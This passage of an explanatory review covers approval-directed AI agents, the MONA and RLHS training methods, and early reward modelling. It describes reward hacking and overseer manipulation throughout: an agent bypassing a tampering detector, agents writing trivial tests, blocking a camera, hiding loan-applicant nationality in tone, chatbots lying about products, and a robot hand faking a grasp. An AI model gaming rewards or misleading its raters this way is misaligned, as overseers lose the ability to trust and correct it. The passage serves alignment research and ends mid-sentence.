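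With enough training, an agent can find a hidden way to earn reward that even a good detector misses. In early tests, the detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each one slightly, and bypassed the detector in 46% of episodes.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than soundness, because the approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, which made it far more accurate than a person would be, and the averages cover only two training runs per method. The guarantee also requires tampering to affect every query equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong an assumption for many real settings, where an action might raise the ratings only of queries about itself. For example, when Hugh reads the misleading meal-kit proposal as a query,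 its wording raises only its own rating. As Christiano had noted on Arbital, an approval-directed agent has an incentive to manipulate the overseer only when she sees its proposals, but it may then choose actions that distort her judgement merely by being viewed. MONA, a later training method covered in the next section, also leaves the agent with a reason to sway whoever approves its actions.

### Approval-based amplification

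Researchers also tried to strengthen the overseer until no agent could mislead her. One method, amplification, grew out of Christiano's plan for improving the overseer and agent together. A person answers questions with the help of a model M, and the two working together are called Amp(M). Developers can train M either to imitate Amp(M)'s answers or to give answers that Amp(M) approves of. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

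In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assessed approval-based amplification combined with training that also penalises the model for anything that a person consulting it considers potentially catastrophic. If a model is trained by imitation instead, and the imitation works perfectly, the result behaves like a huge tree of people consulting one another. In the approval version, the tree also contains models throughout, each maximising the approval of a person who is consulting an older model. To show that this tree is safe, developers would have to show that none of these models games its overseer's approval, which Hubinger thought would be quite difficult to guarantee.

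He also warned that approval directly rewards M for fooling the person. M might therefore be more likely to deceive her, hide facts from her, or make its own workings harder to inspect. Making M harder to inspect would also weaken the safety checks. But he thought approval might also help these checks by training M to provide more useful information, which would make Amp(M) a better overseer.

People are often better at recognising a good idea than at producing one, so approval-based training might lead to ideas that nobody would have thought of. It might equally lead to ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be useless. People will notice flaws that show up quickly, but if the flaws take years to appear, the training could look better than it is until then.

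Hubinger mentions a version that recovers the tree of people. The overseer decides what she would have done before she sees the model's answer, then bases her approval on how close the answer comes to that. A persuasive answer can't change a standard she has already set, but the model also loses the reward for a good idea that she didn't have herself.

### Turner's objection

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that developers should abandon approval-directed agents with a wide range of possible actions. He described the general pattern as an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. If the actor's only motive is to get high grades, it will search for plans that fool the grader, whatever the grader is supposed to measure, and the developers will have to strengthen the grader against an agent they built.

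Turner illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard, or about whether she would judge him to be working hard. If he cares about her judgement, he gains from deceiving her. If he cares about working hard, he might still misjudge how hard he is working, but he has no reason to seek out such mistakes.

Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that could withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was reasonably smarter than the actor. He granted that approval-directed agents search over actions, which are far fewer than complete plans. He expected little trouble if only a few simple actions were available. But if an action could be a three-paragraph description in English, he thought a smart agent would find and exploit seriously misleading descriptions.

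His objection concerns what the finished agent is trying to achieve. It applies to Christiano's 2014 decision rule, but not to every system trained with grades, because an agent can learn from grades without coming to care about them.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner had compared a flawed grader with values that somebody had already instilled successfully. The mother also has to instil the value in her son, and she might get it slightly wrong. He might come to value difficult work in general, take harder and harder courses, and get worse grades. Likewise, if developers mistakenly reward an AI system for putting a picture of a diamond in front of a camera, it may learn to value pictures of diamonds. In Shah's view, any method of using human judgement to shape an agent can go wrong in this way, and an agent that effectively pursues the wrong value will still do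 harm.

Shah also argued that a grader can be imperfect as long as the agent can't exploit its errors. The 2δ guarantee requires the same of Hugh's ratings. Shah thought a good grader would see the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, and would reject plans that made the agent much more capable without improving the grader. Turner answered that instilled values can be imperfect too, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a system that searches for the highest grade.

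Turner and Shah did not settle which approach would be harder in practice. Turner's argument is a strong reason not to make approval an agent's goal and then let the agent search widely. As Shah replied, avoiding this doesn't remove the need for sound evaluation, because a misled overseer can also instil the wrong values during training. A later section covers experiments that measured how often trained models mislead their raters.

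### Judging a plan by the present overseer

Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, tries to make approval-direction work without amplification, which he doesn't expect to work well. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification.) He builds on a 2018 comparison by Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher. An agent that maximises the output of a utility function may edit the function to produce a higher number. Designers can prevent this by making the agent evaluate every plan with its current function, which gives a low score to editing the function. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's approval may manipulate the person. If it instead evaluates every plan by the person's current judgement, brainwashing them gets a low score.

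Byrnes estimates that a useful system would need billions or trillions of evaluations, far more than a person could make. The agent would therefore have to use a learned model of the overseer, and nobody knows what happens when the model's evaluations differ from the real person's. The limits of the overseer's knowledge may also hold the agent back, because an agent inventing a new technology will consider plans in terms that the present overseer has never heard of.

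Byrnes thinks human pride shows that such a motive is at least possible. Someone who admires an honest friend may badly want that friend's approval and still refuse to lie for it. The lie would work on the real friend, but the friend they imagine while deciding would be appalled. Byrnes notes that other motives sometimes override this one, and he doesn't claim to have a plan for building an AI system on this basis.

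A commenter on the post asked what would correct the imagined person's judgement if it drifted from what is good. An agent could check its model by asking the real overseer, but then it would again depend on answers from someone it can influence.

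## Rating actions before or after their outcome is known

In his 2014 essay, Christiano allowed the imagined overseer, Hugh, to see how an action turned out before rating it. Suppose the agent, Arthur, recommends a freezer that the shop describes as compact, and Hugh rates the recommendation at 0.8. When the freezer arrives, it blocks the kitchen door, so Hugh changes the rating to 0.1. The later rating is better informed, and an agent that learns from such ratings will start to check measurements.

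Suppose Hugh wants a smaller food bill, and rates Arthur at the end of each month by the total in his budgeting app. Arthur opens a credit card that the app doesn't track and puts half of the shopping on it. The total falls by half, and Hugh gives Arthur 0.9. If Arthur had asked beforehand about using an untracked card, Hugh would have rated the idea close to 0. Waiting for the outcome made Hugh's rating worse because Arthur could affect what Hugh saw.

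### Reward hacking in one step and in several

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues for rating actions before anyone knows how they turn out. It distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In a single-step hack, an agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken opinion because users like agreement. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that increase the reward only in combination. Arthur's use of the credit card is a multi-step hack, because opening the card doesn't lower the total by itself, and Arthur can't hide any spending until the card is open.

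Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect than single-step ones, because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one. The agent may also reach situations that no person has seen before, where an overseer can't tell a brilliant plan from a bad one that happens to score well.

Scalable oversight researchers try to help the overseer understand more of what an agent might do. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) instead trains the agent to use only plans that the overseer already understands.

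### The training objective

If rᵢ is the reward at step i, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose its action at that step to maximise

rᵢ + E[γ · rᵢ₊₁ + γ² · rᵢ₊₂ + …]

The sum continues to the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Training therefore favours an action that achieves nothing now if it leads to high rewards later, even if nobody understands why.

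Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, rᵢ. The agent then has no reason to learn plans that pay off later, including good ones. MONA restores some foresight by adding a second score, so that the agent maximises

rᵢ + Approvalᵢ

The overseer can rate how useful an action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues call this non-myopic approval. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later in the task, but mainly ones that the overseer expects to work.

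Suppose Hugh gives 0.5 for keeping the present credit card and 0.4 for opening another, because he sees no need for one. At the end of the month, the total in the app would earn Arthur 0.6 if he shopped honestly and 0.9 if half the spending were hidden. With γ = 1, ordinary training compares 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 with 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so Arthur learns to open the new card. MONA compares only 0.5 with 0.4, so Arthur learns to keep the old one. This works as long as Hugh sees no good reason for the new card, even if he doesn't suspect a trick.

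If Hugh had liked the idea of a second card because of its cashback offer, MONA would have taught Arthur to open it. Arthur would then have a way to hide spending, and might discover at the next step that using the card makes the total look better. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent can stumble into a hack this way. They think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because a long plan that looks good but is bad is hard to find by accident.

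Approval can come from a person, a reward model, or another AI system that looks for signs of good practice. An overseer could even commission a research project to judge one of the agent's steps, provided the researchers don't see what the action led to. The agent could explain its action before the overseer rates it, although this gives it more scope to mislead her within a single step.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

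Farquhar and colleagues express the advantage of MONA as a theorem about causes and effects. They draw a diagram in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity X if a path of arrows leads from its action, through X, to a reward that counts when training adjusts that action. Let aᵢ be the action at step i, sᵢ the state of the world that it immediately affects, and T the last step. According to the theorem:

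- An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every state from sᵢ to s_T and every reward from rᵢ to r_T.
- A MONA agent has an incentive to control sᵢ, rᵢ and Approvalᵢ, but no later state or reward.

The proof follows the arrows. In ordinary training, there is a path to the reward at any later step j:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

In MONA, rⱼ doesn't count when training adjusts aᵢ, so the agent gains nothing from whatever lies along the path after sᵢ.

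The agent does have an incentive to control Approvalᵢ, so it can gain by making a human rater expect good results from a bad action. The theorem also requires the overseer to set Approvalᵢ before she sees any later state. If she waits to see what happens, the diagram gains an arrow from sᵢ₊₁ to Approvalᵢ, and the agent again has a reason to control what she sees.

Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If a model has picked up a lasting goal elsewhere in its training, it may pursue a multi-step hack that MONA never rewarded.

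### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a programming task with two steps. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a problem, such as deciding whether a triangle with given sides is isosceles, and writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected answer. Another copy of the model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover a good range of cases. The first copy then writes a program and is rewarded according to the share of its own tests that the program passes.

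Suppose all ten tests use isosceles triangles. Every test is correct, and a program that always answers "True" passes them all. If more varied tests would have caught mistakes and lowered the program's score to 0.7, the easy tests raise the reward for the program by 0.3 without lowering the reward for the tests. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with that gain. MONA trains that step only on the score for the tests, which is the same in both cases.

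The researchers ran each method ten times on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, then passed them with programs that didn't solve the problem. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA model's, but it did worse on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with either method tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

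The score for the tests did not reward variety, so the MONA model presumably kept writing varied tests because it already did so before training. A model that started out writing lazy tests might have kept doing that too. The task was also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this subtly affected what it learned.

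MONA doesn't prevent the agent from cheating within the second step. The agent can still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, because doing so needs no preparation in the first step.

### Two boxes and a camera

The second environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid based on an earlier example by Stuart Armstrong. In most experiments it is four by four, with a hole in the bottom left corner and two boxes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push the other in undetected and then push in the first as well.

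An honest agent that needs five steps gets a reward of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The hack gets 2 − 0.50 = 1.50 even if it takes all 50 steps allowed, so ordinary training favours it. To produce approval for MONA, the researchers worked out the best policy for putting exactly one box in the hole, then scored each step by the total reward expected from following that policy afterwards. A step that leaves four more to go gets an approval of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while pushing a box towards the camera gets 0.92 if it leaves eight, so the agent heads for the hole instead.

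With exact calculations in place of a neural network, the agent behaved as intended when it optimised one step ahead, but blocked the camera when it could plan far enough ahead. When the approval contained random errors, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task. Even with large errors, the researchers found a planning distance that gave good performance without this hack. When they made blocking the camera take more steps, the agent could safely plan further ahead. In practice, developers won't know how many steps a hack takes and will have to guess cautiously.

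A neural network gave similar results, although one of the three ordinary training runs never found the hack. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives as well as which actions it happens to try.

The approval in this environment came from a policy that already behaved exactly as the designers wanted. In March 2026 an independent researcher tested what happens when a model has to learn the approval instead (Heath 2026, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*). Heath trained one simple classifier to estimate how likely a move was to be part of the intended behaviour and another to estimate how likely it was to be part of the hack, then used the first estimate minus the second as the approval. The table compares the best run with figures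 from the data Farquhar and colleagues had released.

| Training | Episodes with the hack | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent neither hacked nor did its job in 88.1% of episodes. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. An agent that has learned so little might also be unable to carry out the hack, so the 0% hacking rate is weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges. The second classifier also had to learn what the hack looks like, and developers would have no examples of a hack that nobody had noticed.

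### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer who finds it hard to predict whether a step is useful might prefer to try it and see. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a third task, in which a model summarises loan applications and then decides on them. Ordinary training taught the model to covertly include forbidden information about nationality, while MONA did not. The researchers gave the summary to a frozen model, one that no longer learns, which made the decision. The reward for that decision then served as approval for the summary.

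Like decoupled approval, this breaks one connection between the agent's action and its reward, because the agent can no longer coordinate with its later self. But the agent can still influence the frozen model. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, which swayed the frozen model's decisions, and the multi-step hack returned.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. They list six ways to set approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

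| How the overseer sets approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself and whether the step would help | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | She can misjudge the step |
| She relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
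| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
| She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| She lets the agent finish the task in reality and passes on the rewards | The agent has the same incentives as in ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The third method is weak, even though traders in the prediction market don't see the outcome either, because they bet on what the final reward will be. If a trader noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary, she would predict a high reward and have no reason to mention how the agent would get it. The overseer would then approve a hack without understanding it.

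### What developers give up

MONA also discourages good plans that the overseer can't follow. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because an expert asked beforehand would have disapproved.

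The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose approval for a move equals the total reward an expert could expect by playing on from the resulting position. The agent picks the move with the highest immediate reward plus approval. The expert's own move is one of the options, and its score is the total she could expect from the current position, so the agent's choice scores at least as much. If the agent does this at every step, its expected total is at least as high as the expert's. A chess player who could perfectly predict how well she would do from any position could therefore train an agent that chooses better moves than she does. This guarantee doesn't cover errors in the overseer's forecasts, which a real overseer will make.

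Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training 2025 systems with MONA. They thought developers could still detect most hacks and fix them before they did serious harm, and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where developers can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They expected MONA to become necessary, though not sufficient, once developers could no longer count on detecting or fixing important hacks.

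MONA resembles the usual form of RLHF, which is already myopic because raters typically score a chatbot's replies one at a time. MONA can also let an agent pursue real rewards for a limited number of steps, with the overseer's forecast replacing any rewards after that. Developers can then choose any point between RLHF and ordinary reinforcement learning, which is useful as they train systems on longer tasks.

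The resemblance also explains why MONA can't prevent sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A flattering reply gets its high rating in a single step, so developers need a better rating of the reply itself. One way to get it is to rate the reply after its outcome is known.

### The case for hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the fact that the value of advice depends on what happens when somebody follows it. A rater who scores a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to predict that outcome, and the chatbot has just influenced her prediction. Training on such scores rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic about its advice.

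The researchers compare two ways of valuing a conversation. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, given what she believes after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value is the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts. If a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none, buying any of its televisions scores −1 because it lacks the required feature, and buying nothing scores 0. A purchase that has the required feature scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

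If the chatbot falsely claims that one set is 8K, the customer may be 90% sure that it is the cheapest suitable one. The foresight value of the lie is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot admits that no set is suitable, she buys nothing and the value is 0. Training on foresight therefore favours the lie. The world model has the true specifications, so the hindsight value of the lie is −1, and training on hindsight favours the honest answer.

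Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) rates a chatbot's advice after simulating its outcome. In the shopping task, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A world model determines whether the product meets her needs, and a judge sees this result before rating the conversation. In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues used a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the customer, the world model and the judge. They trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course). When the judge rated conversations immediately, the shopping chatbot's ratings rose during training while the real value of its advice fell below 0. When the judge saw the outcome first, both the ratings and the real value rose.

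They then tested shopping chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked about three products with hidden features, and decided whether to buy one. Half got answers from a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half from one trained with hindsight. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5. The buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

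| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Real value of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome, even though one was leading many customers to buy the wrong product. They could see the difference once they had a single piece of information about the outcome.

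The training ratings came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that human ratings given in hindsight would train a chatbot equally well. The outcomes were also unusually easy to judge, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. On a separate benchmark, hindsight training reduced a measure of sycophancy from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700. These changes are small, but both chatbots had trained only on shopping.

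### Where the two methods conflict

Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for a single-step hack, and point to their loan experiment as an example of how feedback based on outcomes can fail. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to rate actions before their outcomes are known and to use other methods, such as scalable oversight, against single-step hacks.

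But the loan and shopping experiments differ in what counts as a good outcome. The researchers designed the loan data so that using nationality raised the reward, although they didn't want the model to use it. A better view of that reward only helped the agent pursue the wrong thing. In the shopping experiment, the outcome was whether the customer got what she had asked for, which is close to what the designers wanted. Hindsight helps only if the overseer would still care about the outcome she sees after learning how the agent brought it about.

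The source of the outcome also matters. In RLHS, the world model predicts how a purchase will turn out without using the conversation as input. The chatbot's advice inevitably influences which television the customer buys, but it can't change what the world model predicts about that television, such as the quality of its screen. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort these predictions even if they are inaccurate, because the world model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot writes.

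The chatbot can still learn to exploit errors already in the simulation. Suppose the simulation covers only the first month after a purchase. A pair of headphones that breaks after fourteen months will look as good as a pair that lasts ten years, and better if it is cheaper. Training will then teach the chatbot to recommend the flimsy pair, without making any misleading claims. People who see real outcomes may catch this if they wait long enough, but an agent can also tamper with real outcomes more easily. Arthur can't change a simulated bank balance that a separate program calculates, but it can prevent spending from showing up in Hugh's real app.

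In the television example, the customer can easily see how the outcome came about. The chatbot recommended a set, she bought it, and it had the wrong screen. When an agent spends a month reorganising a company's accounts, the owner may see only that profits have gone up. If she knows everything the agent knows, this result is extra evidence, which does no harm in the derivation behind informed approval. But if she doesn't know that the agent has moved a large debt to a subsidiary, the result will make her more confident in a mistaken rating.

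Rating actions in hindsight suits short interactions whose results are easy to check and hard for the agent to alter, such as shopping advice. For long tasks in which the agent could arrange what the overseer sees at the end, non-myopic approval is more suitable. But MONA still depends on the overseer making good forecasts, and people usually learn to forecast by seeing how earlier decisions turned out.

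Hugh could examine the results of last month's purchases and use what he learns to rate this month's proposals in advance. His experience with the freezer would make him ask for measurements. Training on each new proposal would use only his advance rating, so Arthur would gain nothing from manipulating how that purchase appeared to turn out. But if Hugh still believed that the second credit card had halved his food bill, he would rate the next proposal to open one highly. Christiano raised the same difficulty with Wei Dai's suggestion of approving actions that had worked before.

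## What reward modelling took as its target

Christiano later helped develop reward modelling, the form of RLHF in which a reward model stands in for the raters. Those raters worked much faster than the imagined Hugh and usually knew much less about what they were judging.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used reward modelling to teach agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed a way to extend it to tasks that people can't judge unaided. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) applied it to a language model, GPT-2. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

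| | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Leike and colleagues, 2018 (a proposal) | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people rate | Two clips of behaviour, 1–2 seconds each | Outcomes of the agent's behaviour | Four continuations or summaries of a text | Four to nine replies to a prompt |
| Who rates | Contractors, sometimes the researchers | The user | Freelancers working through Scale AI | About 40 contractors who passed a screening test |
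| Time per rating (reflective) | 3–5 seconds | Not fixed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Information and help (informed) | The clips and a short guide to the task | Assistance from agents trained earlier | The source text and brief instructions | The prompt, detailed instructions and a chat room for questions |
| Protection against misleading behaviour (sound) | New ratings throughout training | New ratings, and earlier agents that look for faults | A penalty for straying from the original model; new ratings in some runs | A penalty for straying from the original model |
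| Stated target | Behaviour that a human overseer prefers | The user's intentions | Tasks defined by human judgement | The user's intentions, as the raters infer them |
| Stated caveat | Ratings gathered only at the start can lead to bizarre behaviour | Errors may accumulate from one agent to the next | Raters did not evaluate the quality the researchers wanted | The preferences are those of a particular group |

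### Judgements in seconds

In the 2017 experiments, a rating typically took about four seconds, so one person could give 10,000 in about 11 hours. In 2015, Christiano had been thinking of about a week per rating.

In many of those experiments, rating quickly probably did little harm. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. A backflip is easy to recognise, and everything that matters about it is visible on the screen, so a week of thought would hardly change anyone's rating. The raw rating and the reflective approval are therefore practically the same.

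The researchers looked for ways to use less of the raters' time. People needed a while to work out what was happening in even a very short clip. Beyond a certain clip length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range. They also had contractors play each Atari game for five minutes before rating clips of it. Even so, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert from human ratings, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

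Text takes longer to judge because somebody has to read it. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four options at a time so that they could make several comparisons after reading the source text once. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters up to nine replies, and nine replies give 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt.

Raters' haste seems to have affected what a model learned when Ziegler and colleagues trained it to write summaries. They used 60,000 human judgements for each of two collections, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles and 96% of the posts.

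Copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the model's news summaries and found errors in only one, and their instructions had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. But they didn't think accuracy could explain why raters preferred the copies to human-written summaries. Raters can check very quickly whether a sentence appears in the source, so those who mainly looked for copying could get through more work. The researchers concluded that the raters had evaluated something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

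OpenAI responded by improving the rating process in its follow-up project, *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*. It put a lot of effort into data quality and paid a few contractors a flat rate to compare the summaries. This gave them less reason to rush, though it is still far from a week of reflection.

### Facts that raters could not see

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the method, describes the best-known failure of the early work. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The raters saw a flat picture that lacked the information they needed to judge depth, so looking for longer would not have helped much. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which let raters estimate depth.

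The evaluation was neither informed nor sound. The raters lacked a fact, and training pushed the robot towards the positions where that fact mattered. The robot only had to try many positions and keep the ones that scored well, which required no notion of deceiving anybody. The white lines gave the raters the missing fact, which stopped this particular behaviour.

DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a post about the same research, described the method more confidently, as one in which a human can spot and correct any undesired behaviour. But the ratings rewarded the fake grasp until someone spotted it.

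For the simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues removed the usual reward's penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, because torque isn't visible in a video. This was reasonable for an experiment about learning from human preferences, but it narrowed the target to what a viewer can see. A robot that ran smoothly while straining its motors would get the highest rating.

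InstructGPT's raters judged replies to prompts that other people had written. Ouyang and colleagues note that the raters couldn't see a prompt's context and had to infer what the user wanted. The researchers told them to skip tasks that were very unclear, and generally also tasks that required expertise they didn't have. Skipping keeps uninformed ratings out of the training data, but the finished model can still answer the kinds of questions that raters skipped, because it generalises from the others. Ouyang and colleagues considered this generalisation promising, since InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code, although both were rare in its training data.

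Ouyang and colleagues at first also asked raters whether a reply was potentially harmful. They dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the reply. Instead, they asked narrower questions, such as whether the reply contained violent content.

The InstructGPT researchers met a form of the informed oversight problem when they tried to measure honesty. A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, and the researchers could not read the model's beliefs from the network. They therefore measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true. This works well when the rater has the facts at hand. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from a text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. If an answer depends on facts outside the prompt, the rater has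 to know them already or look them up.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

To turn comparisons into rewards, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people usually, but not always, choose the better clip. Let r₁ and r₂ be the total rewards that the reward model gives to two clips. It then predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If r₁ is 3 and r₂ is 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip is about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so even an overwhelmingly better clip should lose 5% of the time.

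This allows for carelessness but not for a mistake that every rater makes. Suppose a real grasp and a fake one look identical on film. Raters will choose each about half the time, and the reward model can fit their choices only by giving both the same total reward. If the fake is easier to perform, the agent will learn it. More comparisons would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal any difference.

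New ratings during training catch some errors. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. Leike and colleagues reproduce a similar result from another Atari experiment, in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model. The reward model scored the agent higher and higher while its real score in the game collapsed. In both cases, raters who saw the behaviour could have marked it down and corrected the reward model's mistake. New ratings are much less useful when the raters make the mistake themselves.

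For language models, researchers added a second safeguard. Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for a summary y of a source text x. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training would produce that summary, and ρ(y | x) for the probability that the original model would. Ziegler and colleagues trained their model to maximise

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

The second term penalizes the model for producing text much more often than the original model would. It has several purposes, including keeping the model within the range where the reward model's scores are reliable.

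An ideal learner with this objective writes each summary with probability proportional to ρ · exp(r/β). Suppose the original model would write a certain misleading summary a billion times less often than a good one, but the reward model scores the misleading one 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the value used for news articles, the trained model would still write the misleading summary about 7 million times less often, but with β = 0.03, the value for Reddit posts, only about 58 times less often. So the penalty limits how far training goes in search of high scores, but it doesn't make the raters harder to mislead. The penalty also rules out good summaries that the original model would hardly ever have written.

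One of Ziegler and colleagues' failures came from a programming error, not from the quality of the ratings. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a training run, much as a worker at Toyota can pull a cord to stop the production line. The freelancers of 2019 could only choose between samples and lacked that kind of authority, which Christiano's overseer always had.

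### Outcomes, intentions and preferences

Hugh, the overseer in Paul Christiano's approval-directed proposal, rates proposed actions. The contractors in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) instead compared clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the one "in which better things happen". They were told to judge only what they saw in the clips and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

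The agent then learned to maximise its predicted rewards over many steps. In the robot tasks, a reward 100 steps ahead still counted about 61% as much as an immediate one. Such an agent pursues a goal it has learned from people, so it is less like Arthur than its training on human judgements would suggest. It also has an incentive to take steps that nobody approves of if they lead to clips that somebody will like, and MONA removes this incentive.

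Leike and colleagues present this division of labour as an advantage. The user only has to judge outcomes, and the agent works out which actions lead to them. The user can therefore train the agent to do things she couldn't do or demonstrate herself. They assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

Reward modelling moved back towards the 2014 rule when it was applied to language models. InstructGPT got a separate score for each reply, so a whole reply was in effect a single action.

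It is harder to say what the score measured. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to act on the user's intentions, including implicit ones such as not being misled. But they write that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the raters and the researchers who instructed them. They also mention a more demanding standard from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who had argued for principles that people with different moral beliefs would endorse on reflection. Ouyang and colleagues say they used inferred intentions "for simplicity" and that the area needs more research.

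Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They say truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, so in this respect they knowingly trained for something other than what they wanted. Using the evaluation standard in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. A rater could therefore follow the training instructions perfectly and still reward a reply that the researchers would have rejected.

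### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues knew that people can't evaluate everything they might want an agent to do. The work may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a company's computer network. Its effects may take years to appear. For such cases they proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train a series of agents and use each one to help judge the next:

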